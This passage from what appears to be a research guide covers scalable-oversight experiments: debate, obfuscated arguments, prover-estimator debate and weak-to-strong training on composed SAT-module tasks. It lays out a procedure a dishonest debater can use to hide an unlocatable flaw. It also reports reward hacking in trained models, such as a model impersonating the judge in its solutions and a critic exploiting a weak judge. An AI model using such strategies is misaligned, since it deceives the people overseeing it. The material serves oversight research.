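The 2026 version adds o3, which did slightly better than o4-mini, and Claude Opus 4, which did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Today's models are much stronger. The gap between verdict accuracy and error identification is more likely to last than the scores themselves. On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o's verdicts were nearly as accurate as o3-mini's, but it identified the error much less often. Llama 3.3 70B approved 76% of the flawed medical answers. o3-mini caught 96% of the flawed science solutions, partly because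 it tended to reject solutions in general, including 44% of the correct ones.

Some of the gap comes from how the answers were graded. Another model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and even a model that saw the correct and flawed science solutions side by side agreed with the specialists on the first error only 73.8% of the time. A composed task avoids this ambiguity because the builder knows which module is wrong.

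Two of the results are useful to builders of composed tasks. On Lojban, the best model scored 83.7% at classifying sentences of an argument as sound or flawed, while experts scored 92.3%. The Lojban questions were artificial. One program generated a grammatical sentence, another verified it, and scrambling it produced the wrong option. Errors were also especially hard to find in arguments about code when the argument reached the right verdict for a bad reason. The best model identified 23.6% of those and the expert baseline was 26.4%, compared with about 60% for both on faulty arguments that reached the wrong verdict. A builder can make such cases from a parity question by changing two bits instead of one, so that the mistakes cancel and the flawed argument still reaches the right answer.

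### Obfuscated arguments

In all these examples, somebody who examines the right step can see the error. A false argument is more dangerous if nobody knows which step to examine. An obfuscated argument is a long false argument whose flaw neither side of a debate can locate.

Barnes and Christiano described the problem in *Debate update* (2020), after a series of debates in which people played both the debaters and the judges. The questions were physics puzzles, for example about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each debater broke their answer into smaller claims, the next round focused on one of those claims, and whoever won the last round won the debate. Even after Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop debaters from dodging questions or shifting the meaning of their words, dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very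 hard to find. In the early rounds it was unclear which half of the argument contained the error, and there seemed to be no better way to find it than checking every claim.

In one procedure for producing a flawed argument, the dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The claim has to be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater argues for it, then repeats the procedure with the next claim. If the answer is wrong, after many repetitions the debater has a number of useful false claims mixed in with true ones, and never has to know which are false.

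A judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Two honest arguments from the physics debates each contained about 30 claims when less than half of the argument had been written out. The two sides' probabilities for the final claims differed by at most 4 percentage points, so judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build indistinguishable false arguments for all the physics questions they had studied. Their evidence is a set of worked examples. Barnes later acknowledged that the honest debaters might have done better with arguments that relied on several independent lines of evidence.

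*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why debaters can't avoid the problem by writing everything out. An AI system may reach its answer in a short computation even when the step-by-step version that a person can judge is too long to produce. Debate protocols therefore explore a single path through the argument, and somebody has to choose that path.

### Why the honest debater can't point to the error

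Factoring gives the clearest example. The number 8,633 is not prime, because it equals 89 × 97. A remainder test can show this without finding either factor. If N is an odd prime, then 2^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For N = 8,633, the remainder is not 1.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 8,633 is prime. Any composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which here is about 92.9. The debater therefore splits the numbers from 2 to 92 into seven equal intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. This is true of the first six intervals, which run from 2 to 14, 15 to 27, and so on up to 79, but false of the last, from 80 to 92.

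Trial division quickly exposes it for a number this small. Barnes and Christiano instead use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that it isn't prime, but no published method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The honest debater knows that one of the intervals contains a factor but can't say which. A debater who could reliably choose the right half of an interval could keep halving it and find the factor after about 1,024 choices, so pointing to the false step is as hard as factoring the number.

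The honest debater can instead argue that the number isn't prime because it fails the fast primality test, and give a proof that the test is reliable. But the dishonest debater can reply that this proof contains an error somewhere that is too hard to find. Each debater has now given the judge a long argument, and each insists that a step in the other's is wrong. Every step of the honest argument is right, but any step the judge checks in the dishonest one will almost always be right too.

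Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate. A judge might accept that errors in a short proof are easier to find than factors of a huge number, and that failing to find an error is therefore good evidence for the proof. The physics arguments were a worse problem because there was no such obvious way to tell arguments whose errors would be easy to find from those whose errors would be hard to find.

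### Building such cases on purpose

In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of its research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute asks for a dataset of debate questions on which a dishonest system could use this strategy successfully, so that researchers can test protocols against it. Nobody appears to have released one. *FindTheFlaws* doesn't meet this need because experts could find the errors it contains.

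Geoffrey Irving, then at the institute, wrote in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, his 2025 post with Brown-Cohen, that oversight experiments since 2020 had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". In the same discussion, Barnes argued for using well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each question, and for testing whether a protocol gets the right answer very reliably. An experiment that only tests whether a protocol beats a baseline by a significant margin needs many examples, which pushes the experimenter towards shallow ones that are easy to produce. A protocol can beat consultancy on an easy task that gives the dishonest debater nowhere to hide an error.

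Composition can produce obfuscated arguments directly, because the experimenter can know which step is false while the debaters don't. A generator could work as follows:

1. Make 64 SAT modules with unique solutions and record their output bits.
2. Write an argument that lists all 64 bits and concludes that the number of 1s is odd or even. In half of the tasks, change one randomly chosen bit, which also makes the conclusion false.
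3. Tell both debaters the true parity, but keep them from solving the modules.
4. Let the debaters choose modules to open. The judge then sees the module's solution and checks its bit.

When the argument is false, both debaters know it, because the listed bits don't give the true parity. But they can't tell from the parity which bit is wrong. A random guess finds it with probability 1/64, or 1.6%. If the debate instead halves the list at every step, the honest debater has to guess correctly six times in a row, which has the same probability.

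The experimenter can keep the debaters ignorant by hiding a module's clauses until the module is opened, or by making the formulas too hard for them. Hiding the clauses is safer, because formulas too hard for modern solvers are so long that the judge needs a program to check the opened modules. A generator based on products of two large primes would be more natural, since the debaters could discover that the conclusion is false. However, a judge who recognises factoring may distrust any argument that depends on it.

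Either way, the experimenter should test whether the debaters can locate the false step, by privately asking each one to identify it in 400 flawed arguments. A debater guessing at random would get about six right, so more than a dozen correct answers suggests that something in the text reveals the location.

### The matched honest arguments

A judge could reject every obfuscated argument just by rejecting every 64-step argument, so the testbed also needs sound arguments that look the same. Step 2 of the generator provides them by leaving half of the lists unchanged. In those tasks, the debater who defends the list is honest, and the dishonest opponent insists that it contains an error somewhere. The two kinds of task must match in length, layout and the debaters' access to the modules.

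Two more versions, in which the debaters receive the clauses and a solver, show whether the judge can learn anything from an opponent's failure to name an error.

| | Debaters can solve the modules | Debaters can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One bit is wrong | The honest debater names it and the judge confirms it | The honest debater can only say that an error exists |
| All bits are right | If the opponent names no real error, there probably isn't one | The opponent's failure to name an error means nothing |

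In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes describes the hope of finding a protocol that can tell these two columns apart, so that judges can trust long arguments whenever the debaters would have noticed an error. If the judge does badly even in the left column, the problem is the judge or the protocol, not obfuscation.

Accuracy in the right column also has a known maximum. As with any single planted flaw, a judge who can open eight of the 64 modules finds it one time in eight, so the judge can be right at most 56.25% of the time. A judge who scores well above that must be using something other than the modules, possibly the debaters' tone, if models argue more persuasively for what they believe.

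### Prover-estimator debate

A proposed theoretical reply changes who has to find the error. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), the two systems have different jobs:

1. The prover breaks the current claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities that the subclaims are true, including how they depend on one another.
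3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim, and the process repeats until a person can judge the claim directly.

In each round, the protocol compares the estimator's probability for the current claim with the probability implied by its new estimates for the subclaims. The last comparison uses the human judgment instead. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it correctly predicts whether the estimate is too high or too low.

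In the 64-bit argument with one unknown error, the estimator can assign probabilities under which exactly one bit is wrong and each bit has a 1/64 chance of being the wrong one. If it treated the bits as independent, it would give a probability of about 37% that they are all right, even though it knows the conclusion is false. The prover doesn't know where the error is either, so it will almost certainly pick a bit that is right. The estimator's probability for that bit is off by only 1/64, so the prover gains almost nothing from an error that nobody can locate, whereas in ordinary debate such an error helps the dishonest side.

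This defence creates a problem for honest provers. Suppose all 64 bits are right and a dishonest estimator gives exactly the same estimates. It is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 1/64 off on each bit, so the honest prover can point only to small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee an honest prover's success only if the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong.

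One example is a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. Overturning the majority would require changing a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, the errors could be arranged so that the majority always flips, so ρ = 4. In an argument where all m steps must hold, a 1/m chance of error per step can make the conclusion always wrong, so ρ = m, and parity is just as unstable.

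When an argument is unstable, the protocol errs towards rejecting it, whether it is true or false. Barnes objects that this excludes any proof in which every step has to be correct, and that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples. She was commenting on a 2025 version. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected its definition of stability, but her objection still applies. They suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use this protocol for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

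The estimator also has to know roughly what the prover knows. Asked about a prover who can see a flaw that the estimator can't, Irving agreed that a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator can't defend against. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it constructs one with a procedure that needs the true answers, so in practice the estimator has to be trained (the next section covers an experiment that trained models this way). The bound on the estimator's computation also grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round, so a 64-step argument would need several small rounds, such as three rounds of four subclaims each.

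A composed testbed can vary stability without changing the modules. Suppose 40 of 60 modules output the bit 1. If the question is whether most of the bits are 1, ten of those 40 would have to change to alter the answer, so ρ = 4. If the question is the parity of the bits, ρ = 60. If the theory carries over to trained models, honest provers should do much better on the majority question than on the parity question, even though they have to defend the same text.

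## Running debate experiments on composed tasks

OpenAI's introduction to debate describes how two AI systems can debate a question when the full reasoning is too long to show people. The debaters move to simpler and simpler disputes until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly. The 16-module parity task lets an experimenter run such a debate and compare every move with the answer key.

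### A debate about parity

As before, each of the 16 formulas determines one bit, and the question is whether the number of 1s is odd or even. One debater (the proposer) states an answer, and the other (the critic) disputes it.

1. The proposer splits the modules into two halves and states the parity of each. These two claims must be consistent with its claim about the whole, or it loses.
2. The critic picks one half, and the debate continues with that half in the same way.
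3. After four splits, one module is left. The judge checks its solution, and the proposer loses if it claimed the wrong bit.

If the proposer's claim about a group of modules is false, exactly one of its claims about the two halves is false, because two false claims would cancel and make the claim about the whole group true. Suppose the bits are 1011 0010 0110 1000 and the proposer defends "even". There are seven 1s, so the right answer is "odd".

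| Split | Claim in dispute | Claims about the halves | False half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1–16 even | 1–8 even, 9–16 even | 9–16 |
| 2 | 9–16 even | 9–12 odd, 13–16 odd | 9–12 |
| 3 | 9–12 odd | 9–10 odd, 11–12 even | 11–12 |
| 4 | 11–12 even | 11 is 1, 12 is 1 | 12 |

The critic then shows the judge the 20 values that satisfy module 12, in which the output bit is 0. Checking them takes about seven minutes, compared with just under two hours for all 16 modules. The check is even quicker if the proposer has to write out its own values for module 12, because the critic can then name a clause that those values break.

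An honest proposer makes only true claims, so it wins whichever halves the critic picks. The proposer should be honest in half the tasks, so that a judge can't succeed by always ruling against it.

The debate works only if the honest critic can solve the modules and so identify which half is false. Otherwise it has to pick a half at random at each split, as with the obfuscated arguments in the previous section, and reaches the false module with probability 1/16.

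Since the experimenter knows all 16 bits, a program can check whether every claim and every choice is correct. After a wrong verdict, the experimenter can use these results to see whether the critic chose wrongly, and at which split, or whether it reached the false module and the judge misread it.

### How few checks the judge needs

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proved that debate can save this much work on a very wide range of problems. It counts the judge's queries, each of which reads one bit of the problem or of the debate. If an answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge needs at least log₂ n queries in the worst case. If a circuit of s simple gates can compute the answer, log₂ s + 3 queries are enough. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its two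 inputs. The judge reads that gate's location and then three values, its output and two inputs.

Computing the parity of 16 bits takes 15 gates, each of which computes whether its two inputs differ. Naming one gate takes four bits, so seven queries are enough for the judge. Choosing queries at random would hardly help the judge, since the parity of n bits still requires at least log₂ n − 3 queries.

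Brown-Cohen and colleagues say a million-bit input takes around 20 queries regardless of the problem's complexity, but that figure is their lower bound. A circuit with n³ gates could take up to about 63 queries by their method, which is still very few. Counting queries also treats all bits as equally quick to read. In the composed task, reading a debater's claim takes a second but establishing a module's true bit takes seven minutes, so it is more useful to count the modules opened.

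These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. It is an open question whether debates between real language models scale this well, and the parity task is a natural way to test it. The experimenter can run the same models on 4, 16 and 64 modules, let the judge open only one module each time, and see whether accuracy drops as the number of splits rises from two to six.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* analyzes debates in which the critic can't tell which claim is false. In its protocol, the critic picks a claim at random, giving more weight to claims that matter more to the conclusion. The number ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the claims, and is equivalent to the stability measure in prover-estimator debate. If each of d rounds has sensitivity at most ρ, one run of the debate exposes a false conclusion with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. A proposer whose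 argument exceeds an agreed limit on ρ loses immediately.

When a parity claim is split in two, an error in either half changes the answer, so ρ = 2. Four splits give a probability of 1/2⁴ = 1/16. The critic therefore needs about 16 runs, which is no less work than checking every module.

A majority question needs far fewer checks. In the previous section's example, where the proposer claims that 40 of 60 bits are 1, ρ = 4. If most of the bits are not in fact 1, each random check of a claimed 1 finds an error with probability at least 1/4, and eleven checks expose the proposer more than 95% of the time. The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it can query human judgments but can't inspect how they are made.

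### Assigned or chosen sides

The experimenter can assign each debater an answer to defend or let the debaters choose. Assigning opposite answers guarantees that one debater in every parity debate is wrong, so the judge sees many false arguments. But models may argue weakly for answers they would not have chosen, and developers have good reason not to train models to defend falsehoods.

With chosen sides, the proposer gives its own answer and the critic agrees or disagrees. This is closer to how a developer would use debate, but it yields fewer errors to study. A proposer that gets the parity right 90% of the time gives only ten wrong answers per hundred tasks. Debate with chosen sides also may not test resistance to deception. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* objected that it "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and that oversight research needs the adversarial setting.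 The authors agreed that their form of debate isn't adversarial.

When debaters choose their own sides, both can also be wrong. In *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight*, from February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako let two debaters each propose a solution and let the judge reject both. On programming problems where both solutions were wrong, a GPT-5-nano judge was right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time after hearing two consultants who didn't interact. The judge seems to have concluded from the exchange of objections that one of the two solutions had to be right.

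A parity question can't produce this situation, because it has only two possible answers, so one of two debaters who disagree must be right. Asking for the exact number of 1s makes it possible for both to be wrong, without changing the modules.

Debate's results also depend on what the judge can see. Debate had some of its early successes in experiments that hid a text from the judge, partly because the debaters could quote evidence the judge lacked. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full, and found smaller gains over consultancy. With a composed task, experimenters can show an AI judge all 1,360 clauses or only the module left after the last split, and the difference in accuracy shows how much the extra text helps or distracts it.

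### Baselines

Besides the judge alone and the judge who sees only the answer, the usual baseline is consultancy. It is a weak baseline when the consultant is assigned its answer, because, as Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, beating it mainly shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Open consultancy, in which the consultant picks its own answer, is a fairer baseline. Adding a second, independent consultant controls for the extra computation that a debate uses.

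On the parity task, the experimenter can calculate how well an ideal judge would do under each condition. The figures below assume that the proposer or consultant is wrong half the time, that its list of bits contains one false bit when it is wrong, and that the judge can't solve a module unaided.

| Condition | Modules the judge checks | Best possible accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 0 | 50% |
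| Answer only | 0 | 50% |
| Consultant lists 16 bits with solutions | 4 | 62.5% |
| Debate, critic can't solve the modules | 1 | 53.1% |
| Debate, critic can solve the modules | 1 | 100% |

If a judge scores 80% in the last condition, the missing 20 points are due to mistakes by the judge or the debaters, and the record of claims shows who made them.

### Measures

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, and it can overstate how well a gullible judge performs. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. A judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 80%. Another judge approves 70 of the 80 right answers and rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 85%. The second judge is far more useful, but its accuracy is only five points higher.

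Macro-F1 separates the two judges better. For each kind of verdict, F1 is twice the number of correct verdicts of that kind, divided by the sum of the number the judge gave and the number it should have given. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores. The first judge scores 160/180 = 0.89 on approvals and 0 on rejections, so its macro-F1 is 0.44. The second scores 140/155 = 0.90 on approvals and 30/45 = 0.67 on rejections, so its macro-F1 is 0.78.

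Both measures depend on how often the AI system lies. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give the example of a judge who believes whatever the system says. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a side on school mathematics problems, it chose the right answer over 90% of the time, so this judge would look excellent while providing no oversight.

Their alternative is the agent score difference, which measures how much better a system does by telling the truth. The experimenter runs each question twice, once with the system arguing for the right answer and once for the wrong one. If the judge gives the defended answer a probability of p₁ in the first run and p₂ in the second, the score is

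log p₁ − log p₂

With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1, so the score is 0. In practice, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a version based on squared errors, because the logarithm of 0 is infinite.

One experiment tested the measure on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Some debaters had a calculator, but the judge did not. Debate scored highest. Consultancy did worse than rewarding the system for agreeing with what the judge believed beforehand, apparently because talking with the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. The measure requires known answers because the experimenter has to tell the system which side is true. It also relies on models lying competently when told to, which they often don't.

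### Debate on code and grid puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, gives the most detailed account of when debate helps a judge that can see the whole problem. In its experiments, a proposer wrote a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and both then gave two rounds of speeches. A weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The main baseline was open consultancy, which used the same proposer without a critic.

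The team used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver works out a rule from example grids and must produce the exact output grid. The team also considered generated logic puzzles, but *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that its models had already saturated ZebraLogic and a set of truth-teller-and-liar puzzles, so anyone building a testbed from such puzzles today has to generate larger ones.

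Debate improved the judge's macro-F1 in three of five model pairs. The last column of the table below shows how often the judge worked something out for itself in reaching a correct verdict, with consultancy listed before debate.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain in macro-F1 | Judge checked (consultancy, debate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
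| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Grids | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the team gave the judge a simpler prompt, because the consultancy baseline improved. In the three successful pairs, the judges' rate of approving wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points, while their rate of rejecting right ones stayed about the same. The drop in wrong approvals matters for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for faulty work.

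In the successful pairs, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the critic had little to offer. The judge in those pairs also checked less once a critic was present and mostly summarised the critic's opinion.

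Whether debate helped depended on the critic's advantage over the judge. The debaters' ability to recognise right solutions better than they produce them doesn't explain the difference, because every debating model had it, including those in the pairs where debate didn't help.

This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so the experiment can't show whether either matters without the other. A composed task could separate them, because the experimenter can vary the critic's advantage by giving it a solver for some of the modules, and separately vary the judge's checking by requiring it to write out the clauses it has checked.

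Rebuttals had no measurable effect. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement agreed 94–99% of the time with judges who saw the full debate. This result couldn't hold on the halving version of the parity task, because the judge needs all four splits to reach a single module. Code and grid puzzles let a critic point to the error immediately, so they hardly test the part of the theory that depends on several rounds.

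The result also reverses what Elasky and Nakasako found in February, when debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in only one. Their judges did about as well or better when they saw the proposed solutions without any speeches. Those experiments used weaker models, and the programming problems left little room for improvement because both GPT-5-mini proposers were right in 82% of rounds.

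Reading those debates exposed faults in the answer key. Of 1,140 problems in the original programming set, 171 had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous instructions. Repairing the set raised the judges' measured accuracy by 20 to 25 points, more than any gain from debate in the May experiments.

### Fact checks that misled the judge

In a small experiment with Llama models, a debate judge did worse with a few fact checks than with none, although being able to check facts ought to help. A language model wrote page-long descriptions of three invented worlds and 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the descriptions and debated the questions. The judge, either another copy or a smaller 8B model, saw only the debate. It could ask a fourth model, the oracle, whether the description supported particular statements.

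| Questions allowed | 70B judge wrong | 8B judge wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | – |

Some of the new errors came from the oracle. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether it was disputed. The oracle answered no instead of replying that the text didn't address the point, and this undermined a largely true statement by the honest debater. Errors of this kind made up about 60% of the cases in which checking changed the 70B judge's answer from right to wrong.

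The 8B judge instead failed mostly by picking a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater, confirming it, and concluding that the dishonest debater was right.

There were no errors in the 39 debates with 20 questions, but that is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%, so it isn't clear that 20 questions are better than none. The other rows cover 318 debates each, but these aren't fully independent because they include three debates on each of 106 questions. The judge was right 98% of the time without ever reading the description, and may have been relying on how plausible the answers sounded. The experiment didn't test for this, because it had no condition in which the judge saw the two answers without a debate.

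A SAT module removes the first kind of error because the judge's check of a clause gives an exact result, but the second kind remains. Suppose a list of 16 bits has a 50% chance of containing one false bit. If the judge checks one module at random and finds it correct, the chance that the list contains a false bit falls only to 48.4%. A judge who becomes much more confident in the list after this check has made the same mistake as the 8B model. The experimenter can measure this error by asking for the judge's confidence before and after each check and comparing the change with the correct one.

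### Training debaters against a judge

Researchers originally proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. The judge's verdict is the reward, and they hoped a system would learn to give right answers because an opponent would expose wrong ones. The system may instead learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is a form of reward hacking. The reward rises in both cases, so the two can look the same without known answers.

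In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, and its reward was the fraction of eight judge votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received the remaining fraction. In both versions, the team used the correct answers only for measurement, not for training.

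In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy eventually fell. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and it was doing this in almost every solution by 60% of the way through training. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With debate, the correlation between the verdicts and the truth stayed roughly steady for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak.

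That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for right answers. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap, (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6), though the absolute gain is only two points. The stability probably matters more in practice, since a developer without an answer key can't tell when the baseline's accuracy peaks and so can't stop training there.

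The result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Even with the limit, a critic instructed to confirm correct solutions learned to attack nearly all of them, because only attacks earned a reward. In a separate test, the team trained the critic using the known answers. The critic quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth.

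Rebuttals helped here in one case, when the team weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. Accuracy then stayed higher when the model could answer the critic than with a critique alone. Rebuttals didn't help in the May experiments, but that result may therefore not carry over to training, or to judges who can't check an argument for themselves.

In a research update on training with debate games, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that the critic won by exploiting the judge. They trained Qwen3-30B on easier mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The critic learned to attack solutions as incomplete, using harsh language. When it had two turns, it agreed with the solution in the first and attacked it in the second, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the proposer's accuracy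 kept rising. Both results are worth reporting, because the protocol would look like a failure from the judge's rejections alone and a success from the proposer's accuracy alone. The results come from a single run of each protocol.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) tests debate protocols without training any models. It samples 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, then calculates which ones debaters would pick if they chose whatever the judge likes best. Each question takes over 50,000 model calls and costs about $500. On 28 questions in programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs, choosing solutions to please the judge sometimes lowered their accuracy, and adding a critic reduced this problem. Also choosing the most persuasive critiques made no measurable difference, but with so few questions the experiment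 could easily have missed a small effect.

### A failed attempt to train a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models to carry out prover-estimator debate, in which one system breaks a claim into subclaims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They used reading-comprehension questions and started with a one-billion-parameter Llama model in both roles. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no upward trend. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better.

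Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models learn from training, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain it. Their evidence can't distinguish the effect of a mismatch from that of scale. The models were very small by 2026 standards, and many of the subclaims were barely relevant to the claims they were supposed to support. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the estimator's guesses stayed close to 50% throughout, even though it had access to the passage.

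The labels were another problem. The questions had known answers, but the subclaims the prover invented did not, so GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 judged them. Guan and Hou report that the resulting rewards correlated only weakly with correctness, which means a failure to learn could have come from the protocol, the models or the labels. They recommend first confirming that the labels are reliable, for example on synthetic tasks with symbolic ground truth.

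Composed tasks meet this need if the prover must state its subclaims in a fixed form, such as "at least three of the bits in modules 9 to 12 are 1". A program can then label every subclaim exactly. The experimenter can also train the estimator on these labels before the prover starts learning, to test whether the estimator can make good estimates at all.

### A verifier with a known limit

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) rely on a mathematical result to limit what the judge can do alone. The task is to decide whether two graphs (networks of points joined by lines) are identical apart from the labels of their points. They generated 10,000 graphs with about ten points each. The judge, which they call the verifier, was a small neural network whose number of layers limits which pairs of graphs it can tell apart. They chose pairs that set a ceiling on the verifier's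 accuracy when it works alone, so any accuracy above that ceiling must come from the interaction.

Of the four protocols compared, only the one in which a single prover exchanged several messages with the verifier raised the verifier's accuracy. With it, the verifier learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly. The gain over a prover that sent random messages was largest for verifiers too small to solve the task alone. Debate between two provers, two provers with the same goal, and a single message from one prover gave no improvement.

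This is weak evidence against debate in general, because the task suits protocols that let the verifier ask questions. The verifier can pick a point in one graph and ask the prover to find the matching point in the other, which is hard to do consistently if the graphs differ. That strategy is impossible if the verifier can't send messages, and Hammond and Adam-Day think it is harder to learn with two provers. A single kind of module can favour one protocol for similar reasons, so experimenters comparing protocols should use several kinds.

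Their second experiment used Python programs. GPT-4o-mini inserted a subtle bug into one of two solutions to each problem, and the experimenters confirmed that the altered program failed at least one test. With GPT-4o as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, all the protocols did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone, and the best two did around 11% better.

Training initially made some verifiers too strict. Hammond and Adam-Day trained the models only on conversations that ended in a correct verdict. A verifier that rejected most programs at first therefore had few correct approvals to train on, and it became even stricter. They fixed this by replacing the verifier's verdict with the true label in some of the conversations, which requires known answers.

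They also ran each program past the verifier ten times and counted the programs it got wrong every time. Average accuracy hides these cases. A verifier that is right 90% of the time on every program has the same average as one that is always wrong about a tenth of the programs and always right about the rest, but a dishonest prover can reliably exploit the second verifier once it learns which programs those are. On composed tasks, the experimenter can run the same test and then look up what the tasks the verifier always gets wrong have in common, such as the position of the false module or the number of clauses its solution breaks.

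## Running weak-to-strong experiments on composed tasks

Debate is meant to make a judge's verdicts more accurate, whereas a weak-to-strong experiment leaves the supervisor's mistakes in the training labels and tests whether the stronger model learns to repeat them.

### The procedure and the measure

The design comes from Burns and colleagues. On a composed task it has five steps:

1. Generate three separate sets of tasks: one to train the weak supervisor, one for the supervisor to label, and one for testing.
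2. Train a small model on the true answers to the first set, then have it label the second. These are the weak labels.
3. Train the strong model on the weak labels. The resulting model is the student.
4. Train a second copy of the strong model on the true answers to the same tasks. Its score is the ceiling.
5. Score the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model on the test set, using the true answers.

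The usual measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

(student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

The PGR is 0 for a student that does only as well as its supervisor, and 1 for a student that does as well as the model trained on true answers. In an invented example, a parity task has four modules and the supervisor gets 90% of modules right, so by the parity formula it gets 70.5% of whole tasks right. If the student gets 85% of whole tasks right and the model trained on true answers gets 95%, the PGR is (0.85 − 0.705)/(0.95 − 0.705) = 0.59.

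This ratio is noisier than the accuracies used to compute it. With 1,000 test tasks, sampling error alone means the true value could be from about 0.48 to 0.70. With 10,000, the range narrows to about 0.56 to 0.63. A generator can produce the extra tasks with little effort.

The PGR also depends on whether the experimenter scores whole tasks or individual modules. If mistakes on different modules are independent, the three models in the example get 90%, 95.7% and 98.7% of modules right. The student then recovers 66% of the gap measured by modules, compared with 59% measured by whole tasks. The safest approach is therefore to report both figures, and to compare PGRs only between experiments with the same number of modules.

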